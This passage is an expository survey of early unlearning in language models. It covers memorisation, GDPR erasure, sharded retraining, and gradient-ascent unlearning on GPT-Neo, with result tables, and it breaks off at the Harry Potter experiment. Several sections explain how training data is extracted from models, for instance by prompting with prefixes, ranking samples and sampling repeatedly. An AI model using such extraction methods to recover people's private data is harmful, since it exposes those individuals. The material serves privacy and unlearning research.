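# Early work on unlearning in large language models, and what it means for a trained model to forget

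## Background: how language models retain text, and what unlearning first meant

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose something it learned, without retraining it from scratch. The idea is older than large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It began with small statistical models, in cases where a patient might withdraw a medical record and a researcher would want to remove its influence from a model. Between 2022 and early 2024, researchers built the first unlearning methods for large language models, and the material they wanted to remove expanded to include private details, copyrighted novels, offensive replies and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. What these methods can achieve depends on how a model stores what it has learned.

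### How a sentence changes a model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a model of English that has seen the nursery rhyme words "Mary had a little" should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one, even though "the" is a common word. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

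The calculation that turns "Mary had a little" into probabilities uses adjustable values called weights. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion of them. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a half-trained model gives "lamb" a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, at 0.9 about 0.1, and at 1 it would be zero. The loss on a whole sentence is the sum of the losses on its tokens.

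Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight, the training program computes a gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of the step. In practice, the program averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step and works through the entire collection of text this way, sometimes several times.

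A language model spreads what it learns from a text across many weights, so the text can't be deleted like a row in a database, which an administrator can remove without changing the other rows. One training step on "Mary had a little lamb" changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and steps on other sentences then change the same weights again. No one can subtract the rhyme's step afterwards, because each later step was computed from weights that the rhyme had already changed. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) lists this dependence among the main reasons why unlearning is hard. The only clean way to undo the rhyme's effect is to go back to a copy of the weights saved before the model trained on it.

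Facts are harder to locate than passages. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) gives the example of the association between Biden and the US presidency, which appeared in news articles, books and casual messages, so no single document was its source. According to Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a developer can find and delete a document in the training set before training starts, much as in a database, but cannot do the same with a pattern that the finished model has learned from thousands of documents.

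### Memorisation and extraction

Developers train models to generalise, or do well on text outside the training set. But a model can also lower its training loss by learning to reproduce the training text exactly, and some of what it learns is of this kind. Memorisation here means a model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data.

In 2018, Carlini and colleagues demonstrated memorization in a deliberately small experiment. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news, then trained a model of about 600,000 weights, too small to store the whole collection by rote. They stopped before further training would have hurt performance on new text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. They also planted random sequences, called canaries, and compared the probability of each with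 that of similar sequences they had not planted. Stopping training early did not prevent memorization. Differentially private training, which limits each example's contribution and masks it with noise while the model is learning, prevented it but somewhat reduced performance.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that large models can memorise ordinary web text as well as planted secrets. Many researchers had doubted this because the usual sign of memorisation was a much lower loss on training text than on new text, and for GPT-2 the gap was only about 10 per cent. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as a probability far above what a smaller model gave to the same text. They inspected 1,800 candidates and, with help from GPT-2's developers, confirmed 604 as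 training text. Thirty-two of these contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Some of the extracted text had already disappeared from the web pages it came from, so a page's contents could remain in the model even after someone had the page taken down.

That attack recovered 604 passages from 40 gigabytes of training text, which is only a lower bound on what the model had memorised. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, got much closer to the true amount because they had the training data and could prompt with it. They called a passage extractable if the model reproduces it word for word when given the tokens that preceded it in training. By this test GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training set. Larger models memorised more, and so did models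 trained on many copies of the same text. Longer prompts also extracted more. In a sample weighted towards repeated text, GPT-J reproduced 33 per cent of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450.

A model that doesn't reproduce a passage after a short prompt may reproduce it after a longer one, so a failed attempt to extract the passage is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it.

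Improved models still memorise training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered gigabytes of it from open models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted long passages of copyrighted books from 2025 commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*.

By 2021, the Korean chatbot Iruda had produced the home addresses and bank account numbers of real people, which led to a lawsuit under a data protection act. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite the case in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*.

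### The right to erasure

European law already had a rule that seemed to fit. Under Article 17, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*, of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person can require an organisation to erase personal data about them "without undue delay" on certain grounds. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, these include that the organisation no longer needs the data, that the person has withdrawn consent, and that the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The duty is fairly clear for a customer record or a link in a search index. Researchers on unlearning have often assumed that it extends to any model trained on the data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that this reading is "still very much up for debate".

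Regulators disagree about whether a language model stores personal data. In July 2024 the data protection commissioner of Hamburg concluded that it does not, even if a chatbot built on it can produce some. The commissioner reasoned that what remains after training "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). On this view, a person can request deletion of a chatbot's inputs or outputs, but not of anything in the model's weights. The Danish authority took a similar position, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025).

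The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national regulators together, did not accept this as a general rule. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), regulators must decide case by case. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set, and also very unlikely that such data could come out in answer to queries. The test covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This ties a model's legal status to the kind of measurement that the extraction researchers had been making. The opinion did not settle the question, and in July 2025 Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a public consultation on it. In copyright law, a German court held that text memorised in the weights can itself be an infringing copy.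 That ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it.

Nobody can yet say with confidence that Article 17 of the GDPR obliges a company to change a model's weights, but early unlearning researchers assumed that it might.

### Models that could give data back

In one such request, UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, emailed a group at Stanford to say that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers should stop using their data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) print the message at the start of *Making AI Forget You* and ask what complying would mean, given that researchers had already trained thousands of models on those records.

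Unlearning originally meant producing the model that would result from removing the withdrawn record from the training data and training again from scratch. In the vocabulary that later became standard, the withdrawn data are the forget set, the data whose effect should survive are the retain set, and the model trained without the forget set is the retrained model. Training uses random starting weights and a random order of examples, so two runs on identical data end in different weights. Ginart and colleagues therefore require that deletion and retraining give the same probability distribution over models, and Bourtoule and colleagues adopt essentially the same definition.

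Retraining without the deleted data meets this definition, so the only difficulty is the expense. Deletion is also a separate problem from privacy. Ginart and colleagues observe that a program could publish its entire dataset and still carry out deletions perfectly.

A few kinds of model can delete training examples with little computation. Around 2000, Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio developed a method for support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with a boundary whose position depends only on the training examples on or near it. They showed how to add an example to a trained machine through small, exact adjustments that keep the boundary optimal for all the other examples. Reversing these adjustments, which is called decremental learning, removes an example and produces the same machine as training without it. They wanted to test classifiers by leaving out one example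 at a time, and the method was connected to the right to erasure only much later.

Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang introduced machine unlearning under that name in 2015. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes their method as putting a layer of sums between the data and the learning algorithm, so that the algorithm uses only totals, not individual records. For example, a simple spam filter needs counts, such as how many spam messages contain the word "prize". When a user withdraws a message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the filter without going back to the other messages. But this works only if the operator knows in advance which totals the algorithm will need. Gradient descent needs a new total at every step, a gradient at the current weights, and those weights depend on all the earlier steps. Removing a record changes the weights, so the totals saved from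 the original training no longer apply.

Ginart and colleagues worked on k-means clustering, which sorts data points into groups around k centres, each the average of its group. One of their two algorithms rounds every centre to the nearest point on a grid. Removing one data point from an average of thousands rarely moves the centre far enough to change its rounded value, so most deletions need only a quick check. If the check fails, the program retrains. Across six datasets, their algorithms handled deletions more than 100 times faster on average than the ordinary method. They also proposed general design principles. One of these, modularity, means building a model from parts that each depend on a known portion of the data, and it could work for neural networks too.

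### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues built such a system and named it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Suppose a company has 100,000 training examples and splits them into 20 shards.

1. It divides the examples at random into 20 equal shards of 5,000, each example going into one shard only.
2. It trains 20 separate models, one per shard, and passes no information between them.
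3. To classify a new input, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.
4. When a person asks for the deletion of an example, it looks up the shard that holds it, say shard 7, removes the example and retrains model 7 from the start on the remaining 4,999. The other 19 models stay as they are.

The retraining takes a twentieth of the compute needed to train on everything. The result is exact because 19 of the models never trained on the example and the twentieth has been retrained without it. Liu finds the scheme attractive because "the algorithm is the proof", meaning that nobody has to examine the weights to establish that the example is gone. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee in this form holds only if deletion requests do not depend on the published model. It can fail when people request deletion because of what they saw the model do.

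Slicing reduces the retraining a little further. Within shard 7, the company might make five slices of 1,000 examples. It trains on slice 1 and saves the weights, then continues on slices 1 and 2 and saves again, and so on until it has trained on all five. If the withdrawn example is in slice 4, retraining can start from the weights saved after the third stage. If it is in slice 1, the company must retrain the shard from the start. Averaged across the five slices, the work is about 73 per cent of retraining the whole shard, and adding more slices can never bring it below two thirds.

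The measured speedups were smaller than a factor of 20 because requests come in groups and land in different shards. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 requests on a dataset of photographed house numbers 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The speedup disappears when the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards because, by their formula, 60 requests spread at random over 20 shards would hit 19 of them on average.

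The method did worse on harder tasks. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the same arrangement was only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the right label is among the top five guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Each model had too few examples of each class, and voting did not make up for it. In a smaller experiment, starting each shard's model from one already trained on public data closed most of the accuracy gap, but deleting anything from the public data then requires retraining the starting model. Work on the approach continues for image classifiers, and *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops it for deleting an entire class of images.

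### Exact, approximate and accidental forgetting

Sharded training is an exact method because it guarantees the result of retraining without the forget set. Approximate methods aim only to come close to that result. Ginart and colleagues had already sketched how to relax their definition by limiting the distance between the two distributions of models, and some approximate methods came with a proof that they stayed within such a limit. One early method made a single calculated correction to the weights and added noise to mask the example's remaining influence. It worked for simple models such as linear regression, but such proofs are rare for deep networks. Most of what people now call approximate unlearning is further training of a finished model, in the hope that it will behave like the retrained one. Liu prefers to call this "empirical" unlearning because it carries no guarantee about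 the training data.

Neural networks also forget unintentionally. When a network is trained on one task and then only on another, its performance on the first often collapses, because the new training overwrites weights that the old skill needed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Unlike in unlearning, nobody chooses what is lost, and most work on catastrophic forgetting tries to prevent it. In practice, though, the two overlap. In a 2023 competition on unlearning face images, some entrants simply continued training on the retain set and relied on catastrophic forgetting to remove the rest. Catastrophic forgetting is also the main risk of changing a trained model, since any step that disturbs one memory also changes weights that serve other purposes. For that reason, many unlearning methods train on a retain set alongside the forget set.

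### Why these methods did not reach large language models

Training a large language model is extremely expensive, so Jang and colleagues reject every approach that requires retraining each time a person exercises the right to erasure. A company could instead collect requests and honour them all the next time it trains a model, and Liu suggests that regulators might set deadlines to fit that schedule. This would suit a law with long deadlines better than one that requires erasure without undue delay. Retraining also assumes that someone can find the material to be removed, and Liu gives the example of searching a trillion tokens for every reference to Harry Potter.

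Sharding would reduce the compute needed for each retraining, but it would also make the model worse. Much of a language model's ability comes from its size and the amount of text it is trained on, and dividing the text among 20 models leaves each with a twentieth of it. The ImageNet result gives some idea of the damage. The company would also have to run 20 models for every token it generates and, with 50 slices per shard, store a thousand sets of saved weights. A developer has to choose sharding before training begins, so it couldn't be applied to models that already existed. Liu doesn't rule it out entirely, since newer techniques for merging separately trained models might recover some of the lost performance.

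Sharding saves work when the data to delete is in one place, as a patient's record is, but it helps less with repeated text. If the training data were split into 20 shards, a passage that occurs in 60 documents would be in about 19 of them, and deleting it would mean retraining nearly everything. The 2022 measurements by Carlini and colleagues showed that language models memorise repeated text most, so sharding helps least with the passages a model is most likely to reproduce. A developer could put all copies of a passage in the same shard, but would need to know before training which passages people would later want removed.

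The approximate methods for neural networks did not transfer directly to language models either. Jang and colleagues note that most of them dealt with image classifiers and tried to make a model forget an entire class, such as cats or ships, until its guesses on that class were no better than chance. A sentence, by contrast, is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of around 50,000, and the model must still be able to use the same words in every other sentence it produces.

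## Raising the loss on chosen text: the first gradient ascent method

In October 2022 Jang and colleagues proposed a way to make a trained language model forget specific text without sharding or retraining. A developer trains the model on that exact text with every update reversed, usually for fewer than twenty steps. They called this knowledge unlearning and believed they were the first to make a language model forget a chosen sequence of tokens. Most researchers now call it gradient ascent and still use it as a baseline for newer methods, though many consider it too destructive to use alone.

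### Reversing the update

Ordinary training lowers the loss on a sequence x of T tokens:

L(x) = −[log p(token 1) + log p(token 2 | token 1) + … + log p(token T | all earlier tokens)]

Jang and colleagues maximise this same quantity, so only the sign of the update rule changes:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × gradient

That is the whole method. It uses no retain set, and nothing in the objective refers to a retrained model.

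The effect of one step is easiest to follow at the end of the model's calculation, where the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) derives how the log-probability of the target token depends on each logit. The derivative is 1 − p for the target's logit, where p is the target's probability, and −q for the logit of any other token with probability q. Gradient ascent therefore lowers the target's logit by the step size times 1 − p and raises every other logit by the step size times that token's probability.

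Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "Mary had a little" the model gives "lamb" a probability of 0.90, "dog" 0.08 and "the" 0.02. To keep the arithmetic short, let the step act directly on the logits, with a step size of 1. The logit of "lamb" falls by 0.10, that of "dog" rises by 0.08 and that of "the" rises by 0.02. The new probabilities are 0.884, 0.094 and 0.022. Repeating the step gives:

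| Steps taken | "lamb" | "dog" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.884 | 0.094 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.718 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.429 | 0.522 | 0.048 |
| 8 | 0.207 | 0.750 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.980 | 0.011 |

The more firmly a model has memorised a token, the more slowly it starts to forget it. The gradient on the token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so the gradient is small while the model is confident. The first step lowers the probability of "lamb" by less than 0.02, and the eighth lowers it by 0.22.

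"Dog", the second most likely token, gains the most probability from the first step onwards. By the tenth step it has nearly all of it, and "the" has less than it started with. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and proves, for a simplified model, that the most probable alternative always gains. Cha and colleagues criticize gradient ascent for raising the scores of irrelevant tokens across the whole vocabulary, but in this example the irrelevant token gets very little probability. Whether the squeezing effect protects anyone depends on the most probable alternative, which might be a harmless word or another way of writing the same secret.

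The gradient on the target's logit also doesn't shrink as ascent continues. In ordinary training, its size, 1 − p, falls towards zero as the model learns a token, so training settles down. Under ascent, it grows towards 1, and because −log p has no upper limit, the logit keeps falling by almost a full step size each time. According to a theorem in *Stable Forgetting* (2025), this can make the weights or gradients in the model's final layer grow without bound. The method has no natural stopping point, so a developer has to decide when to stop it.

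A real update changes logits only indirectly, through weights that all prompts share. The three-token arithmetic describes only what happens after one prompt, and most of the trouble with gradient ascent appears after other prompts. Most tokens in any passage are ordinary words, so raising the loss on them can damage the model's ordinary English. This objection helped motivate the Harry Potter experiment a year later.

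### Deciding when a sequence is forgotten

Jang and colleagues based their stopping rule on two measures. Both rely on greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

Memorisation accuracy, which they borrowed from earlier research on training, is the share of tokens that the model would guess correctly if it saw the true text up to that point:

MA(x) = (number of positions where the most probable token is the true one) ÷ (T − 1)

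A wrong guess does not affect the next one, because the model always gets the true preceding tokens.

Extraction likelihood was new, and it imitates an attack. The tester cuts the sequence at some position t, gives the model everything before the cut and lets it write the rest. The overlap is the share of n-token runs in the model's output that also occur in the true remainder. Extraction likelihood is the average overlap over all the cuts:

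ELₙ(x) = [sum of the overlaps for t = 1, 2, …, T − n] ÷ (T − n)

Jang and colleagues chose n = 10 because they counted ten correct tokens in a row as a successful extraction. An output of 12 tokens contains three runs of ten, and if one of these occurs in the true text, the overlap is a third. A sequence of 200 tokens can be cut at 190 points, giving prompts of 0 to 189 tokens, so the measure accounts for the finding that longer prompts extract more. Setting n to 5, 20 or 40 instead changed the unlearned model's average accuracy on other tasks by less than 0.1 percentage points.

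A sequence counts as forgotten when both measures are no higher than their average on text the model has never seen. For this average the researchers sampled 10,000 sequences from the validation part of the Pile, the 825-gigabyte text collection on which the GPT-Neo models trained. The thresholds were:

| GPT-Neo model | Extraction likelihood | Memorisation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 4.99% | 29.94% |
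| 1.3 billion weights | 5.68% | 33.27% |
| 2.7 billion weights | 5.53% | 34.02% |

The thresholds are well above zero because much text is predictable. A competent model correctly predicts about a third of the tokens in a document it has never seen.

### Thirty-two passages from GPT-Neo

The passages to forget came from the Training Data Extraction Challenge, a public set of 15,000 fairly easy-to-extract sequences from the Pile, each 200 tokens long. They include software licences, court opinions, email address lists and the publisher's details at the back of a book. Jang and colleagues drew 32 at random and put them all in one batch, so each pass through the forget set was one update. They applied gradient ascent with a learning rate of 0.00005 until the batch averages met both thresholds. They repeated the experiment with five random draws for each model.

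They measured the damage on nine classification tasks, including commonsense puzzles, science questions and Lambada, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. They also used four dialogue tasks, scored by F1, which here measures how much the words of a reply overlap with those of a reference reply.

The two comparisons were OPT and differentially private decoding. OPT is another family of open models, in the same three sizes, whose training data included a deduplicated part of the Pile. It represents the policy of removing repeated passages before training. Differentially private decoding is pure suppression in the terms of this reference, because it leaves the weights unchanged and mixes the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution before picking each token.

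| Size | Model | EL₁₀ (%) | MA (%) | Classification accuracy (%) | Dialogue F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | GPT-Neo, original | 30.9 | 77.4 | 43.4 | 9.4 |
| 125M | after gradient ascent | 1.0 | 27.4 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| 125M | with private decoding | 0.0 | 27.4 | n/a | 7.3 |
| 125M | OPT | 8.6 | 52.9 | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| 1.3B | GPT-Neo, original | 67.6 | 92.2 | 49.8 | 11.5 |
| 1.3B | after gradient ascent | 1.9 | 30.4 | 49.7 | 8.5 |
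| 1.3B | with private decoding | 0.0 | 21.4 | n/a | 7.1 |
| 1.3B | OPT | 23.3 | 67.1 | 50.6 | 12.4 |
| 2.7B | GPT-Neo, original | 70.4 | 93.4 | 52.3 | 11.5 |
| 2.7B | after gradient ascent | 1.6 | 31.0 | 51.9 | 11.1 |
| 2.7B | with private decoding | 0.0 | 24.2 | n/a | 6.9 |
| 2.7B | OPT | 25.6 | 69.2 | 52.7 | 12.9 |

Gradient ascent stopped the recitation in every model, but it did more damage to the smaller ones. The smallest lost most of its ability to hold a conversation. Its dialogue score fell from 9.4 to 2.6 on average, and to zero in one of the five runs. The middle model kept its classification accuracy but lost a quarter of its dialogue score. The largest lost very little and needed fewer updates, 10.8 on average compared with 17.2 for the smallest. The researchers concluded that larger models are better at unlearning.

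Deduplication helped, but the two larger OPT models still reproduced about a quarter of the target text by the extraction measure. The comparison is loose because OPT and GPT-Neo were trained on different data. Jang and colleagues used OPT because the models from the original deduplication study were not public. They also ran a gentler version of gradient ascent, which stopped once the target text was harder to extract from GPT-Neo than from an OPT model of the same size. This version left the largest GPT-Neo model's classification accuracy unchanged and slightly raised its dialogue score, to 12.5. By their estimates, training an OPT model takes 3.5 to 4.3 million times as much computation as unlearning 32 passages from a GPT-Neo model of the same size.

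Private decoding reduced extraction to zero, but in the two larger models it harmed dialogue considerably more than gradient ascent did. In the smallest model, it scored much better on dialogue than ascent, 7.3 against 2.6.

The classification average probably understates the harm. Some of the nine tasks offer only two answers, so a model that had forgotten everything would still get about half of those questions right by guessing. Perplexity, by contrast, can rise without limit. It is e raised to the average loss per token, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On Pile text outside the forget set, the smallest model's perplexity rose from 17.8 to 577.6, and the largest model's from 10.4 to 17.9. Jang and colleagues put these figures in an appendix, arguing that ascent flattens the model's probabilities without much changing which token comes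 first. That may explain the results for the larger models, whose accuracy held up, but it can't explain those for the smallest, which could no longer hold a conversation.

They also reported that unlearning sometimes made models stronger, with gains of 8 to 10 percentage points, but those gains come from the best runs on a single task, Lambada. Across the five draws, the smallest model's Lambada score went from 37.6 to between 2.6 and 45.6, depending on which passages it had to forget. I think this shows instability more than improvement.

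The text the models produced after unlearning supports the same conclusion. Given the first 100 tokens of a publisher's address page, the original 1.3-billion-weight model reproduced the rest almost perfectly. After ascent it wrote "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome." Given another prompt, it kept repeating that it had worked on something "for a while now". The extraction failed, since the model reproduced only about 3 per cent of the publisher's page, but a retrained model would presumably have continued with something sensible.

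### How much text at once, and what kind

Thirty-two passages were close to the most the method could unlearn without harming general performance. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128, average classification accuracy fell from 43.4 to about 36 per cent in the smallest model, from 49.8 to 44 in the middle one and from 52.3 to 44 in the largest. Results varied widely between runs. Unlearning one sample of 128 passages cut the largest model's Lambada score from 62.2 to 0.4, while unlearning another raised it slightly.

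Unlearning the same 128 passages in four chunks of 32, each to the threshold before starting the next, avoided almost all of this damage. Earlier chunks stayed forgotten. Later chunks went much faster, in one or two passes, perhaps because passages in the challenge resemble one another. Working in sequence is convenient for a company that receives erasure requests one at a time. But the faster unlearning of later chunks suggests that ascent on the first chunk had also weakened the model's memory of the other three, which a model retrained without only the first chunk would have kept.

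The kind of text mattered too. In a separate test, the researchers gave the middle model ten passes on eight passages from a single source:

| Source of the passages | EL₁₀ before (%) | EL₁₀ after (%) | Change in classification accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 77.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Software licences | 75.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Computer code | 63.9 | 0.6 | −1.1 |
| Court opinions | 60.4 | 12.1 | −1.1 |
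| Books | 70.2 | 0.0 | −1.9 |
| Web pages | 67.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Biomedical articles | 71.8 | 0.0 | −2.8 |
| Patent backgrounds | 59.4 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

Court opinions were the hardest to forget and remained above the threshold. Forgetting highly patterned text, such as lists of email addresses, did the least harm, and forgetting ordinary prose did the most. A plausible reason is that prose has more in common with the rest of what the model writes, though Jang and colleagues left the explanation open.

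### What the criterion establishes

If a model meets the criterion, someone who types the opening of a passage and takes the most probable continuation will, on average, recover no more of it than they would of text the model was never trained on. The experiment shows that a few updates can provide this protection against the simplest extraction attack.

However, a passage can remain extractable even when the average meets the threshold. Jang and colleagues applied the thresholds to the mean of all 32 passages, and one run on the middle model stopped at an extraction likelihood of 4.2 per cent. If one passage were still fully extractable and the other 31 were not extractable at all, the mean would be only 3.1 per cent. Averaging over prompt lengths can also hide memorised text. A model that recited the last 20 tokens of a passage perfectly, enough for a phone number, but only after prompts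 of 180 tokens or more, would score about 5.3 per cent and pass the threshold for both larger models.

Testing with greedy decoding is another limitation, because chatbots usually sample from the probabilities and a user can ask many times. *Leak@k* (2025) criticises the field's continued reliance on greedy tests for this reason. In one of its examples, once sampling produces the first sensitive token, the model assigns much higher probabilities to the ones that follow.

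The criterion also concerns wording, despite the name "knowledge unlearning". If a passage gives someone's address, the tests check whether the model completes that passage, not whether it answers a question about where the person lives or states the address in a different sentence. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, tested something close to this. They taught a three-billion-weight Llama model two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal, and then used gradient ascent on one of the wordings. They tried six orders of training. In four, only the targeted wording became less likely, and in the other two, the other wording did too. Gradient ascent can therefore make a paraphrase of the targeted text less likely, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

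Jang and colleagues deliberately left out membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a text was in the training data. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (Saha and Sinha, 2025) lists inference attacks and the lack of a comparison with newer differentially private training among the gaps in this line of work. Both papers cite evidence from image models that removing some people's data can make other people's data easier to detect.

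Finally, the average for unseen text may be the wrong target. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, prove that this target is nearly right when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. The probability that a retrained model's accuracy on N such examples differs from its accuracy on new data by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For 1,000 examples and a gap of five percentage points, that is about 1.3 per cent. But the challenge passages were chosen for being easy to extract, and many are boilerplate that exists in other copies, so a retrained model might well complete some of them, such as a standard software licence. Gradient ascent pushed extraction likelihood down to between a fifth and a third of the threshold. Cha and colleagues warn that unlearning past the right point can make the forgotten text stand out, and nobody knows where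 that point is without a retrained model.

### When ascent fails

Later researchers mostly ran gradient ascent on newer models and for longer, which often destroyed the models. In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), a model's knowledge of the retain set in a test built on books dropped to nearly zero after a certain number of steps. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports that the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps and utility fell to exactly zero, and it leaves the method out of its main comparison as "a degenerate boundary case". The range of useful step counts can be narrow. In *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026), a seven-billion-weight Qwen model still leaked planted secrets at a rate of about 87 per cent after 100 steps. At the next checkpoint, after 400 steps, it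 scored zero on everything, including the question-answering probes.

These results do not contradict the GPT-Neo experiment, which used a small forget set and stopped after about a dozen updates, but they show that its outcome depended heavily on stopping then. Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* that adding ordinary training on other text makes the method less sensitive to such settings. Cha and colleagues limited the damage further by using a loss that has an upper limit.

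Mavrothalassitis and colleagues argue that gradient ascent has a more basic problem than stopping too late, because it ignores what the forget set and the retain set usually have in common. Suppose a simple classifier has one weight and 100 training examples that all support the same conclusion, and a developer wants to remove ten of them. Retraining on the remaining 90 gives the same weight, since the average example is the same as before. But if the developer instead raises the average loss on the ten while lowering it on the 90, the two effects cancel exactly. Only the regularisation term, a standard penalty on large weights, is left, and it pulls the weight to zero. Unlearning therefore erases what the classifier had learned, even though the original model was already identical to the retrained one.

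In less extreme versions of this setting, they prove that combining ascent and descent can move the model away from the retrained solution starting at the first step, so stopping early doesn't help. In another small example, the procedure leaves the model at a poor solution that it cannot escape through further training on the retain set.

In their experiments, the researchers compared the predictions of 100 unlearned image classifiers with those of 100 retrained ones, trying many learning rates and stopping times. Most runs either barely changed the original model or broke it. When the forget set was only ten random images, some runs of pure ascent seemed to succeed, but the researchers could identify the right learning rate and stopping time only by checking against retrained models. They call this an illusion of forgetting. For the images with the most influence on the model's predictions,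 no run showed any sign of unlearning.

None of these experiments involved a language model, and Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs cover only simple models and methods. Still, the argument fits the GPT-Neo results, where forgetting ordinary prose did more harm than forgetting email lists. It applies even more clearly to widely repeated facts. A model retrained without one document containing such a fact would still know it, but gradient ascent on that document would make the model less likely to state it.

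The order of training also matters. Yu and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with one to 14 billion weights on four datasets, then used gradient ascent to unlearn the one that had taught them to refuse unsafe requests. Only the timing of the refusal training varied. In the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the average log-probability of a refusal fell by 14.9 when that training came first and by 2.9 when it came last. In nearly every case, the models forgot recently learned material most slowly. In the largest models, the effect of unlearning on mathematical accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order.

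For linear models, they prove that no setting of the method can fix this. Two models trained on the same data in different orders start unlearning with slightly different weights. Each ascent step multiplies the part of this difference that affects the forget set by a factor greater than one, so the models' predictions move apart exponentially. The target for both is the same retrained model, and after enough steps at most one of them can be near it. The proof covers methods that use only gradients from the forget set, as Jang and colleagues' does. It does not establish what a method with access to the retain set could achieve.

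Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, looked for ways to predict the damage. They first showed, on handwritten digits, that several unlearning methods could reach the same forget loss as a retrained model and still give very different predictions, so a stopping rule based on a single score may be unreliable. They then derived two quantities that govern the difference: how distinctive the forget examples are given the retain set, and how strongly a change aimed at the forget examples carries over to the model's outputs on retained ones. A developer can estimate both before unlearning to judge whether a deletion request is likely to be safe for this kind of method.

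## Replacing specific knowledge with generic predictions: the Harry Potter experiment

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of a passage without specifying what the model should produce instead. In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two researchers at Microsoft, proposed supplying a replacement in *Who's Harry Potter?*. They tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from Meta with seven billion weights, forget the Harry Potter novels. They trained it on the text of the books, but replaced target words that only these books would use with ones that would suit almost any story. Their main concern was copyright. In a blog post about the work, they cite reports that Llama's training data included Books3, a collection that holds the Potter series and many other copyrighted books, including novels by one of the two researchers.

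### Two objections to reversing the loss

Eldan and Russinovich report that raising the loss on the books did not give promising results, and they explain why with two example sentences. In one, Harry Potter walks up to somebody and says, "Hello. My name is". A model can predict the next word, "Harry", from the start of the sentence without knowing the novels. Raising the loss on this token would damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the plot. Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted with only a knowledge of English.

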